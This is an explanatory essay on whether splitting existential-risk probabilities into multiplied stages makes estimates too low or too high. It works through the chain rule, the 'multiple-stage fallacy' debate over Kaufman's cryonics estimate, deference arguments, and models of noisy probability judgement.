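# Whether step-by-step estimates of existential risk come out too low or too high

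## What it means to split a probability into steps, and to call the result biased

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A direct estimate of its likelihood gives one probability for the whole event. In decomposition, the estimator instead splits the event into parts, judges the probability of each, and combines the judgements by a rule. The parts are usually stages that must all happen, and the estimator multiplies their probabilities.

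Multiplying many fractions together quickly produces a small number, so critics suspect that estimates built from long chains of stages understate the danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for this suspected error. Estimates that add up many separate routes to disaster may instead be too high. Judging either complaint requires a little probability theory and some idea of what "too low" could mean for an event that has never happened.

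### Why estimators decompose at all

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) names three obstacles in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes. Some candidate causes are so rare that they have left little evidence. Others, especially new technologies, have no precedent. And some scenarios involve several interacting risks, which makes their likelihood hard to estimate. A further problem is that the count of past human extinctions would be zero however dangerous the past had been, because otherwise nobody would be here to count. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) discuss this effect as the "anthropic shadow" in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*.

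Natural hazards are a partial exception. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) cautions that this bound ignores the fragility of modern civilisation, which early humans did not depend on. The survival record is of almost no use for hazards that people have created in the last hundred years.

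In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolates from smaller disasters to extinction, using terrorism as the example. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular relation between an attack's size and its rarity. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking the number seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the trend line would cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

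Decomposition helps researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, because the steps leading to it may have happened before. Beard and colleagues give two examples. Martin Hellman estimated the probability of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Several researchers used the probabilities of two events that are easier to assess, a laboratory-acquired infection and a failure of biosecurity, to estimate the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic.

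How much decomposition helps depends on whether there is data on how often each step succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks with biological attacks in this respect. Analysts of cyberattacks can use breach reports and practice networks to see how often attackers complete a given step, and correct bad estimates accordingly. Sophisticated biological attacks have a modern success rate of effectively zero, so analysts have to guess how a hypothetical attacker would fare at each step, and decomposition only replaces one guess with several smaller ones.

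### Stages that must all happen

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that a dangerous pathogen escapes from a laboratory, spreads, and cannot be contained. Write A for the escape, B for the spread and C for the failure of containment. The chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The bar in P(B|A) means "given", so P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B, or the probability of B assuming that A has happened. If the analyst puts escape at 0.5, spread given escape at 0.4, and failure of containment given both at 0.1, the product is 0.02, or 2%. On these estimates, out of a thousand possible histories, the pathogen escapes in 500, it spreads in 200 of those, and containment fails in 20 of those 200.

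Analysts can easily forget that each stage's probability is conditional on the earlier stages. The figure of 0.1 applies only to the 200 histories in which the pathogen is already out and spreading. An analyst who asked how often outbreaks of any kind defeat containment might arrive at 0.02, because most outbreaks are mild. The product would then drop to 0.4%, a fifth of the right answer. The analyst can leave out the condition only if the stage is independent of the earlier ones, meaning that its probability is the same whether or not they happen.

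Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make one such simplification in *Probing the Improbable*. They split the probability that a scientific risk assessment is sound into the probabilities of an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C). The full product is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C|M,T). They reason that the accuracy of the calculations doesn't depend on whether the theory and model are adequate, so they replace the last term with P(C). They keep P(M|T) because modellers usually derive the model from the theory.

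Many estimates contain a conjunctive chain of this kind without looking like one. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum points out that every such probability presupposes a minimum severity, whether the collapse of civilisation or extinction. An analyst of nuclear war therefore has at least two stages to estimate, the chance of a war and the chance that a war, if it happened, would be severe enough to count.

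The chain rule is an identity, so it holds for any events and any number of stages. With the correct conditional probabilities, a chain of twenty stages gives the same answer for the same event as a chain of three, so the multiplication does not itself lower the result. If the product is wrong, someone misjudged a stage, made an arithmetic error, or described only one of the ways the catastrophe could happen.

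### Several routes to one disaster

A disjunctive estimate covers the case where any one of several routes is enough. Let p and q be the probabilities of two independent routes. Neither happens with probability (1−p)(1−q), so at least one happens with probability

1 − (1−p)(1−q)

If the laboratory escape has a 2% chance and a deliberate release, independent of it, has a 3% chance, the formula gives a 4.94% chance that at least one occurs. If at most one of them can occur, the chance is the sum, 5%.

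The choice of formula hardly matters with numbers this small, but it matters a good deal with larger ones. If two routes have probabilities of 40% and 50%, the chance that at least one occurs is 70% if they are independent, 90% if they exclude each other, and only 50% if the less likely route never occurs without the other. The general rule is to add the two probabilities and subtract the probability that both happen. An estimator who skips the subtraction when routes overlap will get a total that is too high.

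Ord and colleagues apply the plain sum to very small estimates. Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Because the argument can't be both sound and flawed, the two cases can be added, which gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The correction raises the estimate only because the starting number is so small that almost any alternative is larger. The same reasoning would lower a probability close to 100%.

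Actual catastrophes seldom fit either simple formula. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that most of the hazards he reviews seem unlikely to kill everyone on their own, but that one may set off or worsen another. After a nuclear war, for example, the world might be unable to divert an asteroid. Risk analysts use diagrams to represent such connections. A fault tree starts from the failure and traces it backward through "and" gates, where several things must go wrong together, and "or" gates, where one is enough. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts often combine the two, but that dependence between steps remains one of the hurdles in applying these methods to AI. Bayesian networks, which attach a table of conditional probabilities to every node of the diagram, represent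 dependence better but require many more numbers as inputs.

### Bias and scatter

Estimates are biased, in the sense used here, when their errors lean one way on average, whether or not the estimator has a motive, as the word often implies in everyday speech. Scatter is the spread of errors that cancel on average. If the true probability of an event is 10% and four people estimate it at 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%, their errors are sizeable but average to zero. Estimates of 2%, 3%, 3% and 4% are closer together but biased low.

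Averaging more people's estimates reduces scatter but does not reduce a bias they share. Beard and colleagues make this point about expert surveys, and add that groupthink can make a larger group less accurate than a small one.

So even a large disagreement between estimates is not evidence of bias. In the influenza case above, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model as Fouchier for the same risk, and according to Beard and colleagues, the two answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. At least one answer must be wrong by a factor of three thousand or more. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether the model tends to err in one direction, or which direction that is.

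Whether estimates are biased can also depend on the scale used to measure their errors, so anyone who calls them biased should say which scale they mean. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and two people estimate it at 0.1% and 10%. Each is off by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, so their errors cancel on a ratio scale. But the ordinary average of their estimates is about 5%, five times the true risk. This matters for chains of stages because, as titotal notes, multiplying many numbers that each carry an independent error tends to produce results spread over orders of magnitude.

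### Three yardsticks

To find a bias, we need something to compare the estimates with, ideally an observed frequency. An engineer who calculates that a type of pump fails once in 10,000 hours can run enough pumps for long enough to count the failures and learn whether the calculated rate was too high or too low, and by how much.

Forecasts of one-off events can be checked once the outcomes are known. No single outcome refutes a forecast of 2%, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen, but many forecasts together can show calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The Good Judgment Project tracked more than 2,000 people in this way and found some, whom it called superforecasters, who did consistently well. Beard and colleagues report that the superforecasters' success fell off significantly on questions more than twelve months ahead, and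 see no obvious way to infer skill at long-range prediction from skill at short-range prediction.

The last standard for judging a stepwise estimate is the same person's direct estimate. Suppose the analyst whose chain gave 2% for the pathogen is asked directly for the overall probability and answers 10%. Her answers are inconsistent because both describe the same event. She may have set the probabilities of the stages too low, a vivid picture of the epidemic may have inflated her direct answer, or both numbers may be wrong. The gap is a reason to re-examine both estimates, but it measures the error in the stepwise one only if we already trust the direct one.

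There is good reason not to trust a single-step estimate blindly. titotal cites a 2023 survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up with the same pool of people, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the "X" in a 1-in-X chance. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000 lower, even though neither question split the probability into stages.

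The comparison also has to be made within one person, because a group's medians can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two stages. One gives 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. If each is consistent, their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 25%. The median for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the median overall estimate is 9%. Beard and colleagues warn of this effect in surveys about superintelligent AI and extinction.

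A step-by-step estimate of existential risk can be compared only with a direct estimate, because there is no observed frequency to check it against and nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that such predictions cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once". A century of survival would also settle little. Estimates of 2% and 20% for the risk imply survival probabilities of 98% and 80%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. Evidence on whether decomposition makes estimates too low or too high must therefore come from other subjects, where the answer is known, and whether that evidence applies to extinction is a matter of argument.

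### Decomposition among the methods in use

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They also rated ten methods, some in use and some only proposed, on how well each uses the evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it (accessibility) and how useful its results are for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
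|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
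| Surveys weighted by track record or peer rating | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Decomposition appears in several rows of the table. Chains of precipitating events fall under simple models, fault trees and Bayesian networks decompose a risk by design, and a single person can split a risk into mutually exclusive threats before giving an opinion. Many sources in the review did not decompose the risk. 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. Step-by-step estimates for AI have appeared since, notably in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still finds detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe and few methods for assigning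 them probabilities.

The ratings are informal judgements about procedure. Nobody could have scored the methods on accuracy, because there were no outcomes to compare their estimates with, so a "medium" for fault trees doesn't show whether their estimates run low or high. Baum noticed that the methods in the table that produce better results are harder to use. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off but held that researchers could easily improve both the quality of results and ease of use.

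Baum also questioned how often anyone needs a probability estimate. A measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the probability, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Decomposition can therefore be useful even when the resulting estimate is unreliable, since a fault tree can show which failure to prevent.

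## The argument that long chains give answers that are too low

People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, because they overlook how many things must happen for it to come true. Psychologists documented this mistake long before anyone argued that chains of stages make events look too unlikely. Adding a detail to a story can never raise its probability, but in laboratory experiments it often made the story seem more likely. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied this finding to catastrophes.

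People show the same neglect with bare numbers. They overestimate the chance that seven events of 90% probability will all occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events of 10% probability will occur. If the events are independent, all seven likely events occur only 48% of the time, and at least one of the unlikely events occurs 52% of the time. A company founder likewise needs funding, competent staff and willing customers all at once, which Yudkowsky suggested may help explain why only 44% of new ventures survive four years.

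In 2008 he used the point to argue that people underrate the danger of extinction. He described people being assured that a technology is safe "because of A, B, C, D, and E", when the failure of any one of these five safeguards could kill everyone. If each safeguard has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. He also called extinction in the next century a "disjunctive event", because any one of many causes would be enough.

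In this example, safety requires every stage to succeed, so multiplying the probabilities raises the estimate of risk. When critics say that long chains give answers that are too low, they mean too low for the outcome at the end of the chain, which in estimates of existential risk is usually the catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2016

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky criticized people who overapplied the lesson that adding detail makes a story less probable. He accused them of breaking an arbitrary event into apparent stages to make it seem improbable. He had earlier called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a phrase that Loosemore had used for a different complaint in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006). Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican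 nomination by multiplying 50% chances of surviving each of six stages.

His most important criticism is that people forget to condition the later stages on the earlier ones. He suspected that Silver had imagined the late stages while keeping his original beliefs about the race.

People who know the rule may still fail to follow it, because "it's hard to update far *enough*" on a surprise that is only imagined. A forecaster who watches an outsider win four contests will ask what he has misunderstood about the voters. If he only imagines the four wins, he may treat them as luck and keep his old picture of the voters, so his estimate for the fifth contest barely changes. Yudkowsky offered this as a guess about psychology and cited no experiment for it.

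He also argued that estimators overlook alternative routes. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, the listed steps need not all happen, and multiplying their probabilities leaves out some of the ways the outcome can happen. He didn't think this was critical to Silver's forecast, but said he had often seen it elsewhere.

People also tend to give middling numbers. If they avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, a long enough list of stages will drive the product toward zero, even when readers supply the numbers themselves. Yudkowsky thought people who have read about overconfidence were most at risk of this error. When he wrote, prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of passing both remaining stages, which requires roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other. He remarked that such figures would sound overconfident if no market supported them.

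Finally, according to this argument, "If you're a motivated skeptic, you will be tempted to list more 'stages'." The sceptic doesn't have to falsify any number, because the reader's caution at each stage lowers the product of the probabilities.

Leaving out a route can only lower the estimate, but the other errors can also raise it. Assigning middling probabilities to the stages lowers the estimate when the probabilities should be high and raises it when they should be low. Failing to condition on earlier stages lowers it only if those stages make the later ones more likely, and sometimes they make them less likely. For example, a pathogen that kills its hosts within hours may spread less because they die so quickly, so an analyst who judged lethality and spread separately would get a product that is too high.

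In the comments on a reposted version of Yudkowsky's post, some readers objected that people are usually overconfident, whereas the argument about middling numbers assumes they are underconfident. Another commenter replied that the two errors can coexist. An estimator who gives 50% to each of six stages that deserve 90% is underconfident about every stage, but her final answer is 1.6% when it should be 53%, so she is far too confident that the event won't happen. Evidence that people are generally overconfident therefore doesn't refute the argument, although it also doesn't show how they judge the individual stages in a chain.

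### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) listed 31 ways it could fail, including botched paperwork, the collapse of society and a future in which nobody wants to revive him. He gave each a probability and multiplied the chances of avoiding them.

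Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quoted the charges and answered each one. He had used conditional probabilities, and a footnote to his original estimate explained how. He estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong, so the probability of his cryonics company going out of business covered only cases where society had not collapsed first. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed the footnote.

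He partly conceded the point about imagined surprises. He had tried to allow for them, for example by giving a low probability to a computer simulation of him being too expensive to run, since a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. But he agreed that it is very hard to think as if one had really seen the earlier stages succeed, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

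By one commenter's reading of Kaufman's figures, the chance of getting frozen and staying frozen was only about 3%. The commenter argued that if it happened anyway, something would probably explain it, and one simple explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful. Most of the obstacles to revival would then shrink too, especially the risk that nobody ever develops the technology. Kaufman's footnote shows that he asked the right question at each stage, but not that he adjusted some thirty answers to fit a world he thought so unlikely.

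Kaufman thought the only serious route from signing up for cryonics to revival was scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself below 0.1%, and he thought other proposals, such as copies made in other universes, were even less likely. Whether a chain leaves out important routes depends on the subject. To show that Kaufman's did, critics would have to name a route with a substantial probability.

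Kaufman admitted one fault of the kind Yudkowsky described. The first version of his model contained several entries labelled "Other", which together gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He later cut most of that and dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed. By Kaufman's account, Yudkowsky still regarded the revised model as a trick of "unpacking", in which naming more ways to fail makes failure seem more probable.

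Kaufman denied being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and he had fixed his threshold before building the model. Membership cost about $300 a year, and he would have paid at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, so he would sign up if the odds were at least 1 in 33. Setting the threshold first kept him from moving it to suit the answer, but he could still have chosen stages or numbers that favoured one answer.

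Kaufman had earlier run a small exercise that bears on the charge about middling numbers. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman (2012) put a revised list of 24 questions to fellow members of a discussion group on a bus home from New York. Each person settled on an answer before anyone shared theirs, and Kaufman tried to vary the order in which people answered. The results, including his own, are below.

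| Person | Chance that the current process fails to preserve everything needed | Overall odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0% | 1 in 2 |
| Jim | 35% | 1 in 5 |
| Mick | 15% | 1 in 9 |
| Julia | 60% | 1 in 23 |
| Ben | 33% | 1 in 44 |
| Kaufman | 95% | 1 in 1,500 |

Not everyone who worked through the list of 24 stages arrived at a tiny answer. Kelly's overall chance of failure was 35%, which implies an average chance of about 98% of getting past each stage, so at least one person was willing to give extreme numbers. Six acquaintances who were used to talking about probabilities tell us little about people in general, but their answers do show that some people don't habitually give middling numbers.

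The exercise also showed where the six disagreed, which direct estimates would have hidden. Kaufman's pessimism about preservation came largely from a neuroscientist's comment that freezing destroys information in the connections between brain cells. If he had given that stage no chance of failing and kept his other answers, his odds would have risen from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 75.

Kaufman argued that breaking down a large uncertain question makes people think about the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. His example of success was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of potential customers will buy. They estimate the share who pass each step and multiply these shares together. He judged that these estimates "do pretty well", and much better than estimates made without the steps, but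 he gave no figures.

The comparison supports multiplying the probabilities of the steps more than it supports guessing them. A shop calculates its figure for the last step only from customers who completed the earlier ones, so the figure is already conditional on those steps. Yudkowsky thinks people do this conditioning badly in their heads, and Kaufman had no such counts for cryonics.

### Correlated stages and deference

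A later version of the argument relies almost entirely on that conditioning. In the essay *Multiple stages of fallacy*, the pseudonymous writer AronT (2023) argued that multiplying conditional probabilities gives "systematically low answers", and was 75% confident that the essay's claims were largely correct. AronT gave less weight to missed routes, arguing that a well-chosen set of premises covers most of the ways the outcome could happen, and thought this was true of Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover.

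On this account, people underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. The same broad assumptions shape someone's judgement of every stage. A person who believes that institutions usually cope will give low probabilities to a technology being misused, to the misuse going unnoticed and to the response failing. If the first two happen anyway, that belief becomes doubtful and the third probability should rise. But people tend to revise their view of the particular stage and keep the belief. AronT illustrated this with the mostly positive correlations among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, but warned that these correlations deserved almost no trust as evidence.

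AronT added an argument from deference. People often produce these estimates because someone else has given a much higher figure. Each stage that turns out as the other person expected is evidence for that person's view of the world, even if the reasons behind it remain obscure. AronT compared this to a trader who loses money on three different stocks on three successive days. On the fourth day she should hesitate to bet against the market again, even though she hasn't learned a better way to value a company.

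A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an estimator's own view gives each of six stages a 50% chance, but she allows a 10% chance that a rival view, which gives each stage a 90% chance, is right. Within either view, the stages are independent. Her probability for the first stage is therefore 54%. If she uses 54% for all six stages, the product is 2.5%.

The correct calculation takes 10% of the rival's answer for the whole chain and 90% of her own:

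0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 6.7%

This is nearly three times as high because each success shifts her confidence toward the rival's view. After four successes, she should give that view a 54% chance of being right, which makes the fifth stage 72% likely.

How much deference raises the answer depends on how much credence the rival view had at the start. If it had 1% instead of 10%, the correct figure is about 2.1%, compared with 1.6% without updating. The argument also applies to pessimists. Someone who doubts each of six safeguards should defer more to the optimists with each safeguard they imagine holding. The argument is therefore a reason to think that a chain understates the probability of its final outcome when its stages have a common cause and their probabilities aren't conditioned on the earlier stages. It is not a general reason to think extinction more likely.

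### A theorem about endless sequences

AronT also appealed to mathematics to argue that an idealised reasoner would defer in this way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them day by day, while a slower process works out which statements it can prove. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

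For the result, take a logical inductor and an endless list of statements ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on. A reasonably fast program must be able to write the list, and the statements must be consistent with the inductor's axioms. Write Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, and ∧ for "and". Then

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

Once the reasoner has assumed enough of the program's statements, it becomes nearly certain of the next one, however unlikely that statement looked on its own.

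The proof combines two theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues. One implies that a logical inductor conditioned on additional axioms is a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. The other, "provability induction", shows that for any efficiently generated list of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if a proof would take far longer. Once the inductor treats the program's statements as axioms, each of them is trivially a theorem, so it comes to assign a high probability to the next one. The paper compares provability induction to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later ones.

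An argument about AI or a pandemic might have six premises, and the result doesn't constrain the probabilities of six premises because it only describes a limit. Another theorem in the same paper shows that changing a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. The paper's example sets every probability to zero on the 23rd day. So whatever conditional probabilities a sceptic gives to six premises, some logical inductor gives exactly those numbers on its first six days.

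The difficulty would remain even if the reasoner learned faster. Any six statements can begin many different endless lists. One simple program might continue the list with "the catastrophe happens" and another with "the catastrophe does not happen". The reasoner can't be nearly certain of both continuations at once, and the theorem gives no reason to favour either.

Early on, a logical inductor may not even have sensible conditional probabilities. In an example from the paper, on day 17 it assigns 12% to two statements both being true but only 1% to one of them, so the usual formula would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues warned that the properties they proved hold only in the limit or "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds)". The theorem makes it look reasonable to defer to a source with a long and unbroken record, but the claim that people defer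 too little over a handful of stages has to rest on evidence about people.

### Three claims under one name

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" covers several claims, and readers who accept one can easily think they have accepted the rest. It could mean that multiplying the probabilities of stages is invalid, which is false because the chain rule is an identity. Some defenders of the method jokingly call this belief the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", while accepting that estimators can misuse the rule. Yudkowsky first demanded that estimators use the right conditional probabilities, which presupposes that multiplying them is correct. But he also advised against the whole style of reasoning, and *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

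According to the same entry, the alleged problem is that one can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true. The small number can still be correct as the probability of a detailed account, since a sufficiently detailed account of any event was improbable beforehand. The mistake is to present it as the probability of the event itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name could refer either to the analysis in stages or to the particular mistakes. The commenter thought that, in Kaufman's case, critics had pointed to the presence of many stages instead of giving an argument.

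Whether people who multiply stages usually get answers that are too low is an empirical question, and the participants in this dispute had little evidence. Yudkowsky gave two examples, and the outcome of one of them, cryonics, is still unknown. Kaufman replied that settling the matter would take many more cases, and asked readers to send some. Another participant recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used the method "all the time" and that nobody there had thought it inaccurate, but gave no scores to support this. AronT believed that the answers do come out too low, but admitted to having seen no good evidence of it in practice.

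Whether or not long chains generally give answers that are too low, a writer can steer readers by choosing the stages. Someone who never gives any stage more than 90% will give an event at most 73% if it is divided into three stages, and at most 35% if it is divided into ten. A writer who wanted a higher estimate of the risk could treat the dangers as a single stage and divide the safeguards into ten. A simple check is to merge two stages and estimate them again as one, since a consistent estimator would get the same final number.

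## How errors in single steps carry into the product

Avoiding extreme probabilities lowers the product when the stages are likely and raises it, often by a much larger factor, when they are unlikely. A simple model of judgement error shows how large these effects are and how they change as an estimator adds stages.

### A model of noisy judgement

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assumed that people estimate the probability of an event by recalling past episodes and counting those that included it. In their model, people sometimes misread an episode, either counting one that did not include the event or missing one that did. Both mistakes have the same probability, d.

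Suppose the event occurred in 95 of 100 remembered episodes, and d is 0.1. On average the person recognises 85.5 of the 95 and wrongly counts 0.5 of the other five, so her estimate averages 86%. If the event occurred in only five episodes, she recognises 4.5 of them and wrongly counts 9.5 others, for an average of 14%. Her memory doesn't favour either answer. There are simply more episodes to get wrong on one side than on the other. If p is the right probability and q is the average stated one, then

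q = (1 − 2d)p + d

The formula leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, lowers higher probabilities and raises lower ones. This shrinkage toward the middle is strongest near 0% and 100%.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives the same formula without assuming any misreading. In its model, a person recalls or imagines N cases and counts the successes, then adds β extra successes and β extra failures before working out the fraction. The adjustment makes sense because a small sample can mislead. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it shouldn't conclude that she will always hit it. The person's average answer follows the formula above with d = β/(N + 2β). If N is 8 and β is 1, d is 0.1.

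On this account, shrinkage is a sensible correction for a small sample and makes single estimates more accurate if the assumption behind it is roughly right, but it can still distort their product. If a person considers every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible for each of 20 stages, and treats the stages' probabilities as unrelated, her starting estimate is 50% for each stage and about one in a million for the whole chain. Had she made the same assumption about the whole event, she would have started at 50%. Anyone who divides a fairly likely event into 20 stages should expect most of the stages to be very likely, and pulling every estimate toward 50% doesn't account for this.

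### Likely and unlikely stages

The table shows what the formula does to three chains when d is 0.1.

| Stages | Right product | Stated product | Stated ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Three of 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.0027 | 22 |
| Four of 0.9 and one of 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 4 |

A stage pulls the product down if its right probability is above one half and pushes it up if it is below. But counting the stages on each side doesn't give the direction of the total error, as the last chain shows. Dividing the formula by p gives the factor by which each stage distorts the product:

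q/p = (1 − 2d) + d/p

The factor is lowest for a stage that is certain to happen, where it is 1 − d, or 0.9 here. It has no upper limit, because d/p grows without bound as p approaches zero. The error in the stage with a probability of 0.02 multiplies the answer by 5.8, and it would take about 19 stages with a probability of 0.9 to cancel that. In a chain for an existential catastrophe, the error in a single very unlikely stage can therefore outweigh the errors in many likely ones.

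In this model, shrinkage also can't fully explain Silver's forecast about Trump, which gave each of six stages 50%. If a stage deserved 90%, a d of 0.1 would lower it only to 82%. Lowering it to 50% would require a d of 0.5, at which point the person's answers contain no information. If the stages really were 90% likely, Silver must have made some other mistake, such as failing to condition on the earlier wins.

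The size of d depends on the person and the task. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, asked students in Dublin about the weather on a random day in Ireland and analysed the answers of 60 of them. The probabilities of "cold and rainy" and "cold and not rainy" should add up to that of "cold", but the students' answers for pairs like this added up to more. In the model, the excess equals d on average, and it averaged 0.235 across four such comparisons. With that much noise, the stated product for six stages of 0.95 would fall to 0.16, and the product for three stages of 0.05 would be about 140 times too high.

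These figures shouldn't be applied directly to estimates of extinction. In the model, nobody's average answer can be below d or above 1 − d. Yet people asked for a "1-in-X" chance of extinction gave a median of 1 in 15 million, and Kelly's answers about cryonics implied an average of 98% per stage. The amount of shrinkage evidently varies with the person and with how the question is asked, and for practised forecasters it has to be measured from their records.

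### Why the direct answer is usually higher

The same noise affects direct estimates, so the two methods can be compared within the model. Suppose d is 0.1 and an event requires six stages, each with a probability of 0.95. A person who estimates the event directly says 69% on average, and the correct answer is 74%. The chain gave her 40%, so the direct estimate is much better. But for an event that requires three stages of 0.05, her direct estimate averages 10%, which is 800 times too high, while the chain's was 22 times too high.

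Costello and Watts showed that, under the model, a direct estimate of the probability that two events both occur is always higher on average than the product of the separate estimates for each event. In their experiment, the students' direct estimates for two kinds of weather occurring together exceeded the product of their separate estimates by 10 to 14 percentage points on average.

Such a gap doesn't by itself show that multiplying gives answers that are too low, because noise alone can produce it. Suppose two independent events each have a probability of 50%. With d at 0.1, the average product is 25%, which is correct, and the average direct estimate is 30%, so all of the error is in the direct estimate.

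### Splitting the same event more finely

The next table shows two events, each divided into equal stages, again with d at 0.1. The correct probability is 0.5 for one event and 0.001 for the other.

| Number of stages | Stated total when 0.5 is right | Stated total when 0.001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 0.0003 |

For the event with an even chance, each additional stage makes the estimate less accurate. With 20 stages, the correct probability for each is about 97% but the stated one is 87%, and these small shortfalls compound when the probabilities are multiplied. As the number of stages grows, the correct probability for each approaches 100% while the stated one approaches 90%, so the overall estimate approaches zero for any event.

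For the rare event, splitting the estimate into stages helps at first. The direct estimate is a hundred times too high, and five stages reduce the error to a factor of about 2.5. Ten stages remove it almost entirely, because the correct probability for each stage is then very close to 50%, where the noise has no effect. With more than ten stages, the estimate is too low. A chain of n equal stages understates the event's probability if the correct total is above (1/2)ⁿ and overstates it if the total is below. For six stages, the dividing line is 1.6%.

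The stages in real chains are unequal, which raises the stated product. For a given number of stages and a given correct product, the stated product is lowest when all the stages are equally likely. For example, five stages of 0.97 and one of 0.1 have a correct product of 8.6%. This is well above the dividing line for six equal stages, so equal stages would give a stated product that is too low, but the unequal stages give 9.3%, which is slightly too high.

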